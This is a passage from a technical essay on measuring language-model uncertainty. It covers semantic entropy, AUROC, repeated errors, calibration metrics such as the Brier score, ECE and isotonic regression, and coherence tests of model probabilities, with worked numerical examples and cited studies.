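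A credence is about a particular proposition, so rival answers to a question can have different credences, but they all get the same semantic entropy. If researchers graded all ten samples in the example about Australia's capital, the right and wrong ones would tie, and the AUROC among them would be exactly 0.5. This doesn't show up in published evaluations because they grade only one answer per question, so every pair in the AUROC comes from two different questions.

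Researchers face the same issue with the parts of long answers, and they distinguish two ways of forming the pairs. Macro-AUROC compares every wrong part with every right one across all the model's outputs, while micro-AUROC compares only parts of the same output.

The AUROC pooled across biographies can differ a lot from the AUROC within each one. Suppose a model writes ten claims about a famous person, nine of them right, and ten about an obscure person, three of them right. A score assigns an uncertainty of 0.1 to every claim about the famous person and 0.7 to every claim about the obscure one. Pairing each of the 8 wrong claims with each of the 12 right ones gives 96 pairs. The score orders 63 pairs correctly, because the wrong claim is about the obscure person and the right one is about the famous person. It orders 3 incorrectly and ties on 30. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC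 is (63 + 15)/96, or 0.81, but within each biography it is 0.5. The score can be used to tell which biography is less reliable, but not which claims in it are false.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) measured AUROC both within single outputs and pooled across outputs in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. They gave more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, tasks with only one correct long output, such as multiplying two matrices or writing out the complementary strand of a DNA sequence. A program could then mark every element by exact comparison, without a judge model. For many models, the AUROC within a single output was between 0.45 and 0.7, so confidence scores were often little better than chance at picking out the wrong elements. Pooled AUROCs were higher when the researchers scored whole lines instead of single elements.

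Amit and colleagues tested scores based on token probabilities and on the confidence that models state in words, but not semantic entropy, so their numbers don't apply to it. Their results do show that a model can have useful confidence scores for larger pieces of text and still fail to locate its mistakes. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) also calculates AUROC both across a whole dataset and within each response, because someone checking a response as the model writes it has only that response to go by.

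The biography test by Farquhar and colleagues mostly compares claims about different people. If the false claims were spread evenly over the 21 biographies, only about one pair in 21 would compare two claims about the same person. GPT-4 may have been less certain about some people than about others, which would raise the AUROC even if the method were poor at finding the false claims within a biography.

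Another way to score a claim is to check whether newly sampled responses entail it. This comes closer to measuring a credence, because counting the responses that support a claim is much like measuring its cluster share. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compares several methods on ten combinations of a model and a dataset. The entailment method did substantially better than the kind of method Farquhar and colleagues used, which turns each claim into questions and measures how much the answers vary. Its AUROC was the highest or within 0.01 of the highest in all ten combinations. The best AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.80.

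### Entropy against cluster share

Cluster shares give rival answers to a question different scores, and there is some evidence that answers with higher scores are more likely to be right. When Pishehvar and colleagues took the answer in the largest cluster as the small model's answer on GSM8K, it was right 31 per cent of the time with three samples, 36 per cent with five and 39 per cent with ten. More samples would not help if the most frequent answer were no more likely to be right than its rivals. The gain from five to ten samples is uncertain, because another run with ten gave 37 per cent.

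Shares can also rank questions differently from entropy, which is why the largest share had the higher AUROC in the five-question example. The largest share can differ even when the entropies are equal. Ten samples that split 4/1/1/1/1/1/1 and ten that split 2/2/2/2/1/1 both have an entropy of 1.75, but the largest share is 0.4 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. A person with credences like these would have a clear favourite in the first case and four equal favourites in the second. Entropy measures how unsettled the whole question is, which matters if a system has to decide whether to look something up, but someone who wants to know how much to trust a particular answer needs that answer's share.

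*Semantic Density* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024) comes closest to a test on real data. It scores one particular response, and the score is high when the other sampled responses are close to it in meaning. This score had a higher AUROC than a later variant of semantic entropy in every case tested, on four question sets. However, it also gives partial credit for answers that are similar but not equivalent, so the gain may not come from scoring a single response. Comparing the largest cluster's share of the samples with entropy directly would take little computation, because both can be calculated from the same cluster counts.

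Neither score works well when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model is asked ten times to name a moon of Jupiter and says Europa four times, Io three times and Ganymede three times. All ten answers are right, but the entropy is 1.09 and the largest share is 0.4. As a credence that Europa is a moon of Jupiter, 0.4 is much too low. The model may be quite certain about all three moons and just pick one each time.

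Dividing by the total over all sampled clusters can cause the opposite problem. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) warns that when a model spreads its probability over many fragments, every cluster has a tiny total, but one can still end up with a large share after normalisation, which looks like confidence in one meaning. The paper instead keeps the raw sum of the string probabilities in each cluster. This makes sense for short answers, but for long ones the raw sums are tiny even if all the model's answers have the same meaning.

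### Errors that the model repeats

Because a repeated error has an entropy of zero, it can never rank above a right answer, and this limits the AUROC. Let $r$ be the fraction of wrong answers with zero entropy and $z$ the fraction of right answers with zero entropy. At best, all the other wrong answers rank above every right one. The repeated errors tie with the right answers that also have zero entropy and lose to the rest. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

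$$\text{AUROC}_{\max}=(1-r)+\tfrac12\,rz$$

If 30 per cent of wrong answers and 60 per cent of right answers have zero entropy, this gives 0.70 + 0.09 = 0.79, which matches the average Farquhar and colleagues reported. So you can't tell from an AUROC of 0.79 alone whether a score finds every inconsistent error and misses every repeated one, or is moderately good at finding all kinds of errors.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Semantic Energy* on how common repeated errors are. They tested Qwen3 8B and Baidu's ERNIE 21B on TriviaQA and a Chinese set of short factual questions, and looked separately at questions where all of a model's samples had the same meaning.

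| Model | Questions | Entropy AUROC, all questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Chinese set | 0.716 | 44% |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.696 | 25% |
| ERNIE 21B | Chinese set | 0.774 | 23% |
| ERNIE 21B | TriviaQA | 0.751 | 14% |

The last column is the fraction of unanimous answers that are wrong, which is different from $r$, the fraction of wrong answers that are unanimous. The two are related through the model's accuracy. In the 0.79 example, a model that gets half the questions right would be wrong in a third of its unanimous answers, which is well within the range in the table. Qwen3 8B on the Chinese questions comes close to the earlier example in which half the unanimous answers were wrong, and its AUROC is similar.

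When a model gives the same answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so entropy has an AUROC of 0.5 on these answers. Ma and colleagues also tried a score based on logits, the raw numbers a model calculates for each token before turning them into probabilities. This score had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67 on the same answers, so the model's internal state differs a little between repeated errors and repeated truths. If a credence is a real state inside the model, as mentalists think, the spread of answers may not fully measure it. Ma and colleagues concede that logits are an imperfect measure, because the usual training objective does not fix their scale.

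In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well several methods distinguish repeated errors from right answers and, separately, inconsistent errors from right answers. They counted an error as repeated if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. The table shows the range of AUROCs over four models and two question sets.

| Score | Repeated errors | Inconsistent errors |
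|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Trained probe | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The contrast for semantic entropy is partly a result of the design, because Tan and colleagues sorted the errors by whether the samples agreed, which is what semantic entropy measures. The other rows are more informative. Asking the model to judge its answer worked better than semantic entropy on repeated errors in every test but one. Its judgement there contained information that its repeated answers did not, which is the reverse of the situation Farquhar and colleagues describe. The trained probe did best, but it had marked examples to learn from.

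Tan and colleagues also found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent. This suggests that most repeated errors are not popular misconceptions that every model picks up from its training data, although Llama is five times as large and would also be expected to know more.

Farquhar and colleagues' claim that their AUROC is a lower bound for confabulations holds as long as repeated errors rank below confabulations. The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of error, so removing the lower one raises it. In the 0.79 example, the AUROC is 1 for the inconsistent errors and 0.30 for the repeated ones. However, Farquhar and colleagues defined confabulations as wrong answers that vary, which made it likely that a measure of variation would find them. The lower bound is some evidence of how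 useful the method is, but not much evidence of whether a model is more confident when its answers are true.

It also matters which kind of error is more common. Farquhar and colleagues think confabulations are a main category of errors, because embedding regression can detect other kinds too and still did worse. Even if that was true of the models they tested, the balance may be different in other models. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger fraction of a larger model's mistakes, and by the formula above its highest possible AUROC can fall as it becomes more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues saw no such decline between 7 and 70 billion parameters. But Amit and colleagues found that models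 trained to reason got more elements right than otherwise identical models, while their confidence scores ranked right and wrong elements less well.

A low AUROC doesn't show that a model lacks credences either. Someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will say so every time. She has a high credence in a false proposition, and in an evaluation her mistake would have lower semantic entropy than every hesitant right answer, which would lower the AUROC.

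Even perfectly calibrated credences can have a modest AUROC. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.9 in half of her answers and 0.6 in the rest, and is right 90 per cent and 60 per cent of the time respectively. The answers she holds at 0.6 include four fifths of her mistakes but also two fifths of her right answers, so her AUROC is 0.70. If she had a credence of 0.9 in every answer and were right 90 per cent of the time, her AUROC would be 0.5, because her credences would not distinguish her right answers from her mistakes.

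## Calibration: the same ranking with different probabilities

The person with perfectly calibrated credences of 0.9 and 0.6 would still have an AUROC of 0.70 if her credences were instead 0.99 and 0.95, or 0.2 and 0.1, even though these numbers would no longer match how often she is right.

### Why rescaling doesn't change an AUROC

Suppose we replace every uncertainty score $u$ with $g(u)$, where $g$ is strictly increasing. Then $g(u_i)>g(v_j)$ exactly when $u_i>v_j$, and $g(u_i)=g(v_j)$ exactly when $u_i=v_j$. Every pair counts the same as before, so the AUROC doesn't change.

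The question about Australia's capital, with ten samples that split 7/2/1, has an entropy of 0.80 nats, or 1.16 bits. This is 0.35 of the highest entropy that ten samples can have. Its exponential is 2.2, the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. Using any of these four scales for a whole set of questions gives the same AUROC, but none of the four numbers is the chance that the model is wrong.

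A strictly decreasing function reverses every pair that isn't tied, so an AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.30.

### Two forecasters and the Brier score

Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that each of 100 answers is right. The answers come in two batches of 50, with 45 right in the first and 30 right in the second. Forecaster A says 0.9 for every answer in the first batch and 0.6 for every one in the second. Forecaster B says 0.99 and 0.95. B's numbers are the tenth roots of A's, rounded to two decimals, so they are a strictly increasing rescaling of A's.

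There are 25 wrong answers and 75 right ones, which makes 1,875 pairs. Both forecasters put 900 pairs in the right order and 150 in the wrong order, and tie on 825. Both therefore have an AUROC of (900 + 412.5)/1,875, or 0.70.

The Brier score, which Kuhn and colleagues decided against for free text, separates the two. For $N$ answers with forecasts $f_i$ and outcomes $y_i$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it is

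$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-y_i)^2$$

A's 45 right answers at 0.9 have a squared error of 0.01 each, and its 5 wrong answers at 0.9 have 0.81 each. Its 30 right answers at 0.6 have 0.16 each, and its 20 wrong answers at 0.6 have 0.36 each. These add up to 16.5 over 100 answers, so A's Brier score is 0.165. B's is 0.230. More than three quarters of B's total squared error comes from its 20 wrong answers at 0.95, which have 0.90 each.

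A forecaster who knew only that 75 per cent of the answers were right could give each one a probability of 0.75. This constant forecast ranks the answers worse than B does, with an AUROC of 0.5 because all the pairs tie, but its Brier score of 0.1875 is better than B's.

The Brier score rewards honest numbers because of a simple identity. If an event has a probability of $p$ and the forecast is $f$, the average penalty is

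$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2=(f-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when $f=p$, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

Applying the identity to each group of answers that share a forecast splits the Brier score into three parts. Let group $g$ contain a fraction $w_g$ of the answers, with forecast $f_g$ and accuracy $a_g$, and let $a$ be the accuracy over all the answers. Then

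$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_g w_g(f_g-a_g)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_g w_g(a_g-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability the forecaster gives a group of answers and the fraction of that group that is correct, so lower values are better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between these groups, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the fraction of all answers that are correct, so it doesn't measure the model's own uncertainty and no forecaster can change it.

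| Forecast | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.165 |
| B: 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.0653 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.230 |
| Always 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

A strictly increasing rescaling keeps the groups the same, so it changes only the reliability column. Changes in that column don't affect AUROC.

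The Brier score adds the three parts together, so very different forecasters can get the same total. A forecaster who said 0.75 for the first batch and 0.45 for the second would be too low by 0.15 both times. The reliability penalty would exactly cancel the resolution, giving a Brier score of 0.1875, the same as for the constant forecast. The scores would be equal even though this forecaster can tell the batches apart and the constant forecast, which is right for the set as a whole, doesn't distinguish them.

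### Expected calibration error

Language-model researchers more often report expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A has an ECE of 0. B's gaps are 0.09 and 0.35, so its ECE is 0.22. People often also plot accuracy against confidence in a reliability diagram. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident forecaster's lie below it.

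*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) summarizes several weaknesses of ECE. Predicting the overall accuracy every time drives it towards zero, as the constant forecast of 0.75 shows. It also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a third forecaster says 0.72 for the batch in which 90 per cent of answers are right and 0.78 for the batch in which 60 per cent are right. This forecaster ranks the batches in the wrong order and has an AUROC of 0.30. With bins 0.1 wide, both forecasts fall in the same bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0. With bins 0.05 wide, they fall in different bins and the ECE is 0.18.

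The binned estimate of calibration error is also biased. If a bin holds only five answers, its accuracy has to be a multiple of 0.2, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 0.9 will differ from it by at least 0.1. The Brier score doesn't need bins, and forecasters can't expect to improve it by reporting anything other than the probability they believe.

Most language-model benchmarks already grade each answer, so adding a calibration score only requires a confidence for each one. Yet Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include them. Readers who want to know whether a current commercial model's probabilities are well calibrated will therefore usually have to test the model themselves.

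### From entropy to a probability

ECE and the Brier score don't apply directly to semantic entropy because it isn't a forecast. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) define uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions and confidence as the model's belief that its answer is correct. Confidence can be compared with whether the answer is correct, but an entropy of 0.80 nats can't be too high or too low until someone converts it into a probability of error.

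Dividing semantic entropy by its highest possible value gives a number from 0 to 1, but that number is not the probability that an answer is wrong. Every unanimous answer scores 0, yet Ma and colleagues found that between 14 and 44 per cent of unanimous answers were wrong.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) used this conversion to compare semantic entropy with five other ways of detecting errors, and reported both AUROC and ECE. Cherif tested four small instruction-tuned models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) on 50 questions from each of three sets, which gave 600 answers. The sets were Google searches, school-level multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, and TruthfulQA questions, which people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The paper abbreviates semantic entropy as "SemE" and uses "SE" for self-evaluation, in which the model rates its own claims from 1 to 10.

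| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation ("SE") | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| Entailment by a source text | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy ("SemE") | 0.527 | 0.083 |
| Judge model | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Entailment by retrieved passages | 0.454 | 0.510 |

The two columns order the methods differently. Self-evaluation ranks answers best but has the third-highest calibration error, while semantic entropy has by far the lowest calibration error but ranks answers only slightly better than chance. Cherif concludes that calibration and discrimination are distinct properties and recommends semantic entropy for systems that need trustworthy probabilities.

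The first conclusion is right, but the figure of 0.083 doesn't support the recommendation. Correct answers originally had slightly higher entropy than wrong ones, so Cherif replaced each score with one minus the score. The original AUROC was therefore about 0.47. After the reversal, a model that gives the same answer five times is assigned a probability of 1 of being wrong, so the reversed score isn't a plausible measure of the model's credence, whatever its ECE.

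Cherif also writes that the reversal has no effect on calibration, which is not true in general. Reversing A's forecasts turns 0.9 and 0.6 into 0.1 and 0.4, and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.5. About 56 per cent of the 600 answers were wrong, so a constant forecast of 0.56 would have an ECE close to zero. A score that barely separates wrong answers from right ones can likewise have a low ECE just because its values lie near the overall error rate.

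He explains the reversed order by saying that small models repeat common misconceptions consistently. That effect should be clearest on TruthfulQA, but the reversed score had an AUROC of 0.45 there, so the original score would have had 0.55. The reversal helped most on ARC-Challenge, where the original AUROC was 0.30, but the models got only 5 of the 200 answers wrong.

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, also report both measures. They computed semantic entropy from five answers per question and converted it with what they describe only as a "monotonic normalization". On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.731 and an ECE of 0.364, while Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.636 and an ECE of 0.458. On the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, Llama had an AUROC of 0.533 and an ECE of 0.843, while Gemma had an AUROC of 0.383 and an ECE of 0.861.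 An average gap above 0.8 between the converted score and the error rate means that, for most of the questions, one was near 0 and the other near 1.

Taparia and colleagues also sorted the TriviaQA questions by semantic entropy and by a similar score computed from answers to paraphrased questions. Where both were low, the model was wrong 17 per cent of the time, but the ECE was 0.635, the highest in the grid. For so large a gap, the conversion from entropy to probability must have given many of these answers a probability of error far above 17 per cent. They take this as a sign that the model is underconfident, but they chose the conversion, and a different one would have given different probabilities. For example, squeezing all the entropies into a narrow range around the overall error rate would leave the AUROC of 0.731 unchanged and bring the ECE close to zero. Without a reason to prefer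 one conversion, an ECE for semantic entropy depends on the conversion at least as much as on the model.

### Recalibrating with labelled questions

Researchers can convert entropy into probabilities using questions with correctness labels. They measure how often the model is wrong at each level of entropy and use those rates as the probabilities of error for new questions. Isotonic regression, a standard method for this, fits error rates that never fall as entropy rises.

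Suppose we have 400 labelled questions with ten samples each, and the samples split in one of four ways:

| Split | Entropy | Questions | Wrong answers | Fitted probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/0 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 9/1 | 0.33 | 100 | 35 | 0.33 |
| 8/2 | 0.50 | 100 | 31 | 0.33 |
| 7/2/1 | 0.80 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |

The error rate falls from 35 to 31 per cent between the second and third rows, so isotonic regression pools them and gives both a rate of 33 per cent. A new question with an entropy of 0.80, such as the one about Australia's capital, gets a 60 per cent chance of error. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly because pooling creates ties, but it never reverses the order of a pair.

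Recalibration can make an enormous difference to the numbers. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, asked models whether they could answer a question correctly and took the probability of "Yes" as the estimate. This is P(True) applied to a question instead of an answer. They compared the estimate with the share of 100 sampled answers that were right, and computed a Brier score from the differences. These are the scores for Qwen3 8B, along with the average score of a forecaster who picks a number between 0 and 1 at random:

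| Questions | Random number | P(True) | P(True) after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.314 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.287 | 0.325 | 0.148 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.280 | 0.473 | 0.090 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.311 | 0.601 | 0.028 |

The model's own estimates were worse than random numbers on three of the four sets. After isotonic regression, they were much better than random on all four. A score of 0.601 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.78, and a score of 0.028 to about 0.17. Isotonic regression can't improve the order of two questions except by turning a wrong order into a tie, so this improvement comes almost entirely from changing the size of the estimates.

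Isotonic regression can produce calibrated probabilities without making the model's own credences calibrated. Suppose a woman says she is certain of her answers but is right 70 per cent of the time. A friend who has noticed this gives her answers a credence of 0.7. The woman's own credence is still close to 1, and it would be odd to call her well calibrated because her friend has learned to discount what she says. Isotonic regression makes the same kind of correction as the friend, using correctness labels that the model hasn't seen.

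Someone could fit the digit-counting rule's scores in the same way and get well-calibrated probabilities. So good calibration after such a fit is not evidence that whatever produced the score has credences.

Entropy might, however, measure a real credence inside the model on an unfamiliar scale, just as a thermometer responds to the air's temperature before anyone marks degrees on the glass. Labels would then only be needed to convert entropy into probabilities. If so, a conversion fitted on trivia questions should also work for biology, arithmetic, and reworded versions of the same questions. If 0.80 nats means a 60 per cent chance of error on trivia but a 20 per cent chance on arithmetic, then the chance of error depends on the subject as well as the entropy.

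A conversion from semantic entropy to probability of error can fail when the subject changes. Cherif's models were wrong on 93 per cent of the TruthfulQA answers and 2.5 per cent of the ARC-Challenge answers, and their semantic entropies barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A conversion fitted on TruthfulQA would give nearly every answer a high probability of error, which would be badly wrong on ARC-Challenge. Cherif tried something similar with thresholds for flagging an answer as wrong, averaging the results over his six methods. Thresholds fitted on TruthfulQA worked about as well on the Google searches as they did there, but were almost useless on ARC-Challenge. Thresholds fitted on ARC-Challenge didn't work well there either, because there were so few errors to find.

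### Cluster shares as probabilities

A cluster share is already a number from 0 to 1, so using it as a probability requires no labelled data. For example, a model might answer "Canberra" in 70 per cent of its samples. To test whether such shares are calibrated, researchers can collect all the questions on which the most common answer has a share of about 0.7 and check whether about 70 per cent of those answers are right. If they are, the share matches the accuracy without any adjustment, which is a much stronger result than a good ECE after isotonic regression.

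Nakkiran and colleagues ran this test in more than 650 evaluations. They used Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Google models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including both base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. They took up to 10,000 questions each from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct, a set of mostly competition-level maths problems. They asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, for the maths problems, step-by-step reasoning. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1 and used a separate model to group the answers by meaning. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE, which avoids hard edges between bins.

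| | Short phrase or full sentence | Step-by-step reasoning on maths |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned models | Many miscalibrated, typically overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

The base models' shares matched their accuracy whether the answers were phrases or sentences. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, although they got far fewer answers right than the largest ones. A weak model can be well calibrated because calibration only requires its leading answers to have small shares when they are often wrong.

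The researchers also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was the base model, and the second had been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The third had also been through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer answers that raters liked. The first two were fairly well calibrated, and the third was significantly worse. The kind of further training a model gets therefore seems to matter, although this comparison covers only one family of models.

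This is the best evidence so far that some language models have something like credences of the right size, but it doesn't come from an AUROC, and it applies least to the models that people use. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79 in 2024 for chat and instruction-tuned models, the kind whose shares are often too high. The AUROC would be the same if every share were inflated in a way that kept the questions in the same order.

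The test checks only the largest share, so if a model's samples split 7/2/1, it checks the 0.7 but not the 0.2 or the 0.1. Nakkiran and colleagues say that calibration of the whole distribution is too strong a property to expect in general, and that it becomes infeasible to estimate when there are many possible answers. But if someone has a credence of 0.7 in Canberra and 0.2 in Sydney, both credences should be calibrated. The researchers also expect that models may be miscalibrated on questions about common misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA, because these questions aren't typical of the text the models learned from.

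In another experiment, the researchers gave five base models small add-ons trained to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. They never told the add-ons which answers were correct. The add-ons predicted the distribution well in the same settings where the model was well calibrated. They did badly where the model reasoned step by step, presumably because it has no settled answer before it does the calculation. This suggests that for some questions, the information in the shares is available inside the model before it answers, which is closer to how we think of a belief than a pattern that appears only after 50 samples.

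### The chance that an answer is right and the model's success rate

On maths problems, an answer's share of the samples can be underconfident as a credence and still be a good estimate of how often the model gives that answer. Suppose a base model reasons through a problem ten times, gets 42 six times, and makes a different slip each of the other four times. Nakkiran and colleagues found that on GSM8K the most common answer in such cases was almost always right, even when its share was well below 1. The share of 0.6 is therefore much too low as a credence that the answer is 42, but it is a good estimate of how often the model solves the problem in a single try.

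Yang and colleagues make this distinction formal. They call the match between a score and the correctness of one particular answer response calibration, and the match between a score and the model's success rate on the question capability calibration. The success rate $\mu$ is the probability that an answer sampled from the model is right. If $s$ is the estimate and $C$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the identity behind the Brier score gives

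$$E[(s-C)^2]=(s-\mu)^2+\mu(1-\mu)$$

The left side is the average Brier penalty for judging single answers. The first term on the right is the penalty for misjudging the success rate, and the last term is the variance of correctness, which comes from the randomness of sampling. If a model answers a question correctly 70 per cent of the time and the estimate is 0.7, the penalty for misjudging the success rate is 0, but the average penalty for single answers is still 0.21. That 0.21 comes from the variation in the model's answers to the same question, not from an error in the estimate.

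Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question to check how well a label based on one answer reflects the model's success rate. With Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, success rates ranged from 0 to 1 both among questions for which one sampled answer was wrong and among those for which it was right. A single label is therefore weak evidence of how well the model can answer a question.

They then predicted whether at least one of $k$ attempts would be right, which has probability $1-(1-\mu)^k$ if each attempt succeeds with probability $\mu$. One set of predictions was based on knowing whether a single sampled answer was right. With Qwen3 8B on 500 maths problems, the mean squared error of these predictions rose from 0.054 for one attempt to 0.154 for 64. A trained probe that estimated the success rate from the model's activations did better, and its error fell from 0.047 to 0.013 over the same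 range. Knowing whether one answer is right can therefore be a poor guide to whether later attempts will be.

Even when a model's credences are perfectly calibrated, the chance that its most common answer is right can differ from the chance that a randomly sampled answer is right. Suppose its samples split 7/2/1 between Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, and these shares are perfectly calibrated credences. Canberra then has a 0.7 chance of being right. The success rate, meaning the share of samples that are right, is 0.7 if the answer is Canberra, 0.2 if it is Sydney and 0.1 if it is Melbourne. Weighting these rates by the credences gives an expected success rate of 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. Someone who tested the share of 0.7 against the success rate would find the model overconfident, although its credences are perfectly calibrated.

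These numbers are also credences in different claims. The 0.7 is a credence in a claim about the world, that Canberra is the capital of Australia, while the 0.54 is a credence in a claim about the model, that its next answer will be right. A person can be sure that she usually gets capitals right and still doubt the answer she has just given.

The usual evaluation compares a question's semantic entropy with whether a separate low-temperature answer is correct. A probability fitted to those labels is the chance that the low-temperature answer is right, given the entropy. Semantic entropy looks more like an estimate of the success rate because it gives each question one number, but the fitted probability is neither the success rate of the samples that produced the entropy nor a credence in a particular answer.

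## Coherence, response to evidence and choice

Besides being calibrated, credences should be coherent, change with the evidence and guide choices. A score can have an AUROC of 1 without any of these properties.

### Why cluster shares sum to 1

In the example about Australia's capital, the shares of Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. They sum to 1, as credences in the three cities should if exactly one of them must be the capital. But fractions of the same ten samples always sum to 1, whatever the model's credences are. The shares also sum to 1 in the version of semantic entropy that uses token probabilities, because Farquhar and colleagues rescale the cluster totals, which length normalisation could otherwise push above 1.

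Raw string probabilities have the same problem if every repeat of a string is counted. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* sums them over 20 samples without dividing, and notes that a cluster's total can exceed 1. If a model gives the string "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and produces it in 12 of the 20 samples, the total is 7.2.

Cluster shares sum to 1 by construction, so the sum is no evidence of coherence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) measured how far the sum of a model's confidence in its different answers to a question departs from 1, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model and 1,500 factual questions. For cluster shares from 16 samples, the departure was exactly zero. When the researchers instead asked the same model how likely each answer was to be right,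 the average departure was 5.06, so the model must often have been nearly certain of several rival answers at once.

### A perfect ranking with impossible probabilities

Suppose a system assigns 0.9 to every true claim in a test and 0.6 to the negation of each one. Every false statement has a lower probability than every true one, so the AUROC is 1. Yet the probabilities of each claim and its negation sum to 1.5 instead of 1.

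Philosophers often use bets to explain what is wrong with this. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in a claim should be willing to pay up to 0.90 for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. A bettor can sell the system a ticket on the claim for 0.90 and a ticket on its negation for 0.60. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the system spends 1.50, gets 1 back and loses 0.50 whether or not the claim is true. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) calls such a set of bets by its traditional name, a Dutch book. If the two probabilities summed to less than 1, the bettor would buy both tickets from the system instead. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of forecasts is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

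A system that assigns 0.9 to every true claim and 0.6 to its negation has an AUROC of 1, but it is incoherent because the two probabilities add up to more than 1. Changing every 0.6 to 0.1 would make it coherent and leave its AUROC at 1. A system that assigned 0.1 to every true claim and 0.9 to its negation would also be coherent, with an AUROC of 0. So AUROC doesn't show whether a system is coherent.

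The Brier score does penalize the incoherent pair if it is computed over both statements. Subtracting 0.25 from each probability gives 0.65 and 0.35, which sum to 1. The total squared error then falls from 0.37 to 0.245 if the claim is true, and from 0.97 to 0.845 if it is false. The system could therefore improve its score without any new information about which claims are true.

### Negation and disjunction

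A coherence test needs no correctness labels, because the rules of probability constrain how the answers to related questions must fit together. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used 160 items, each with three possible labels. Some items were pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For every label, the researchers asked whether it was the right one, whether it was not, and whether one of the other two was. A coherent system's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should sum to 1, as should its probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is Y or Z".

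They tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B. For Qwen they got the probabilities in two ways, by reading off the probability of "yes" as the next token and by asking the model to state a number. These are the results for 480 pairs of a statement and its negation:

| System | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum |
|---|---|---|
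| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 |
| Qwen, stated number | 0.122 | 1.05 |
| Qwen, next-token probability | 0.293 | 0.74 |

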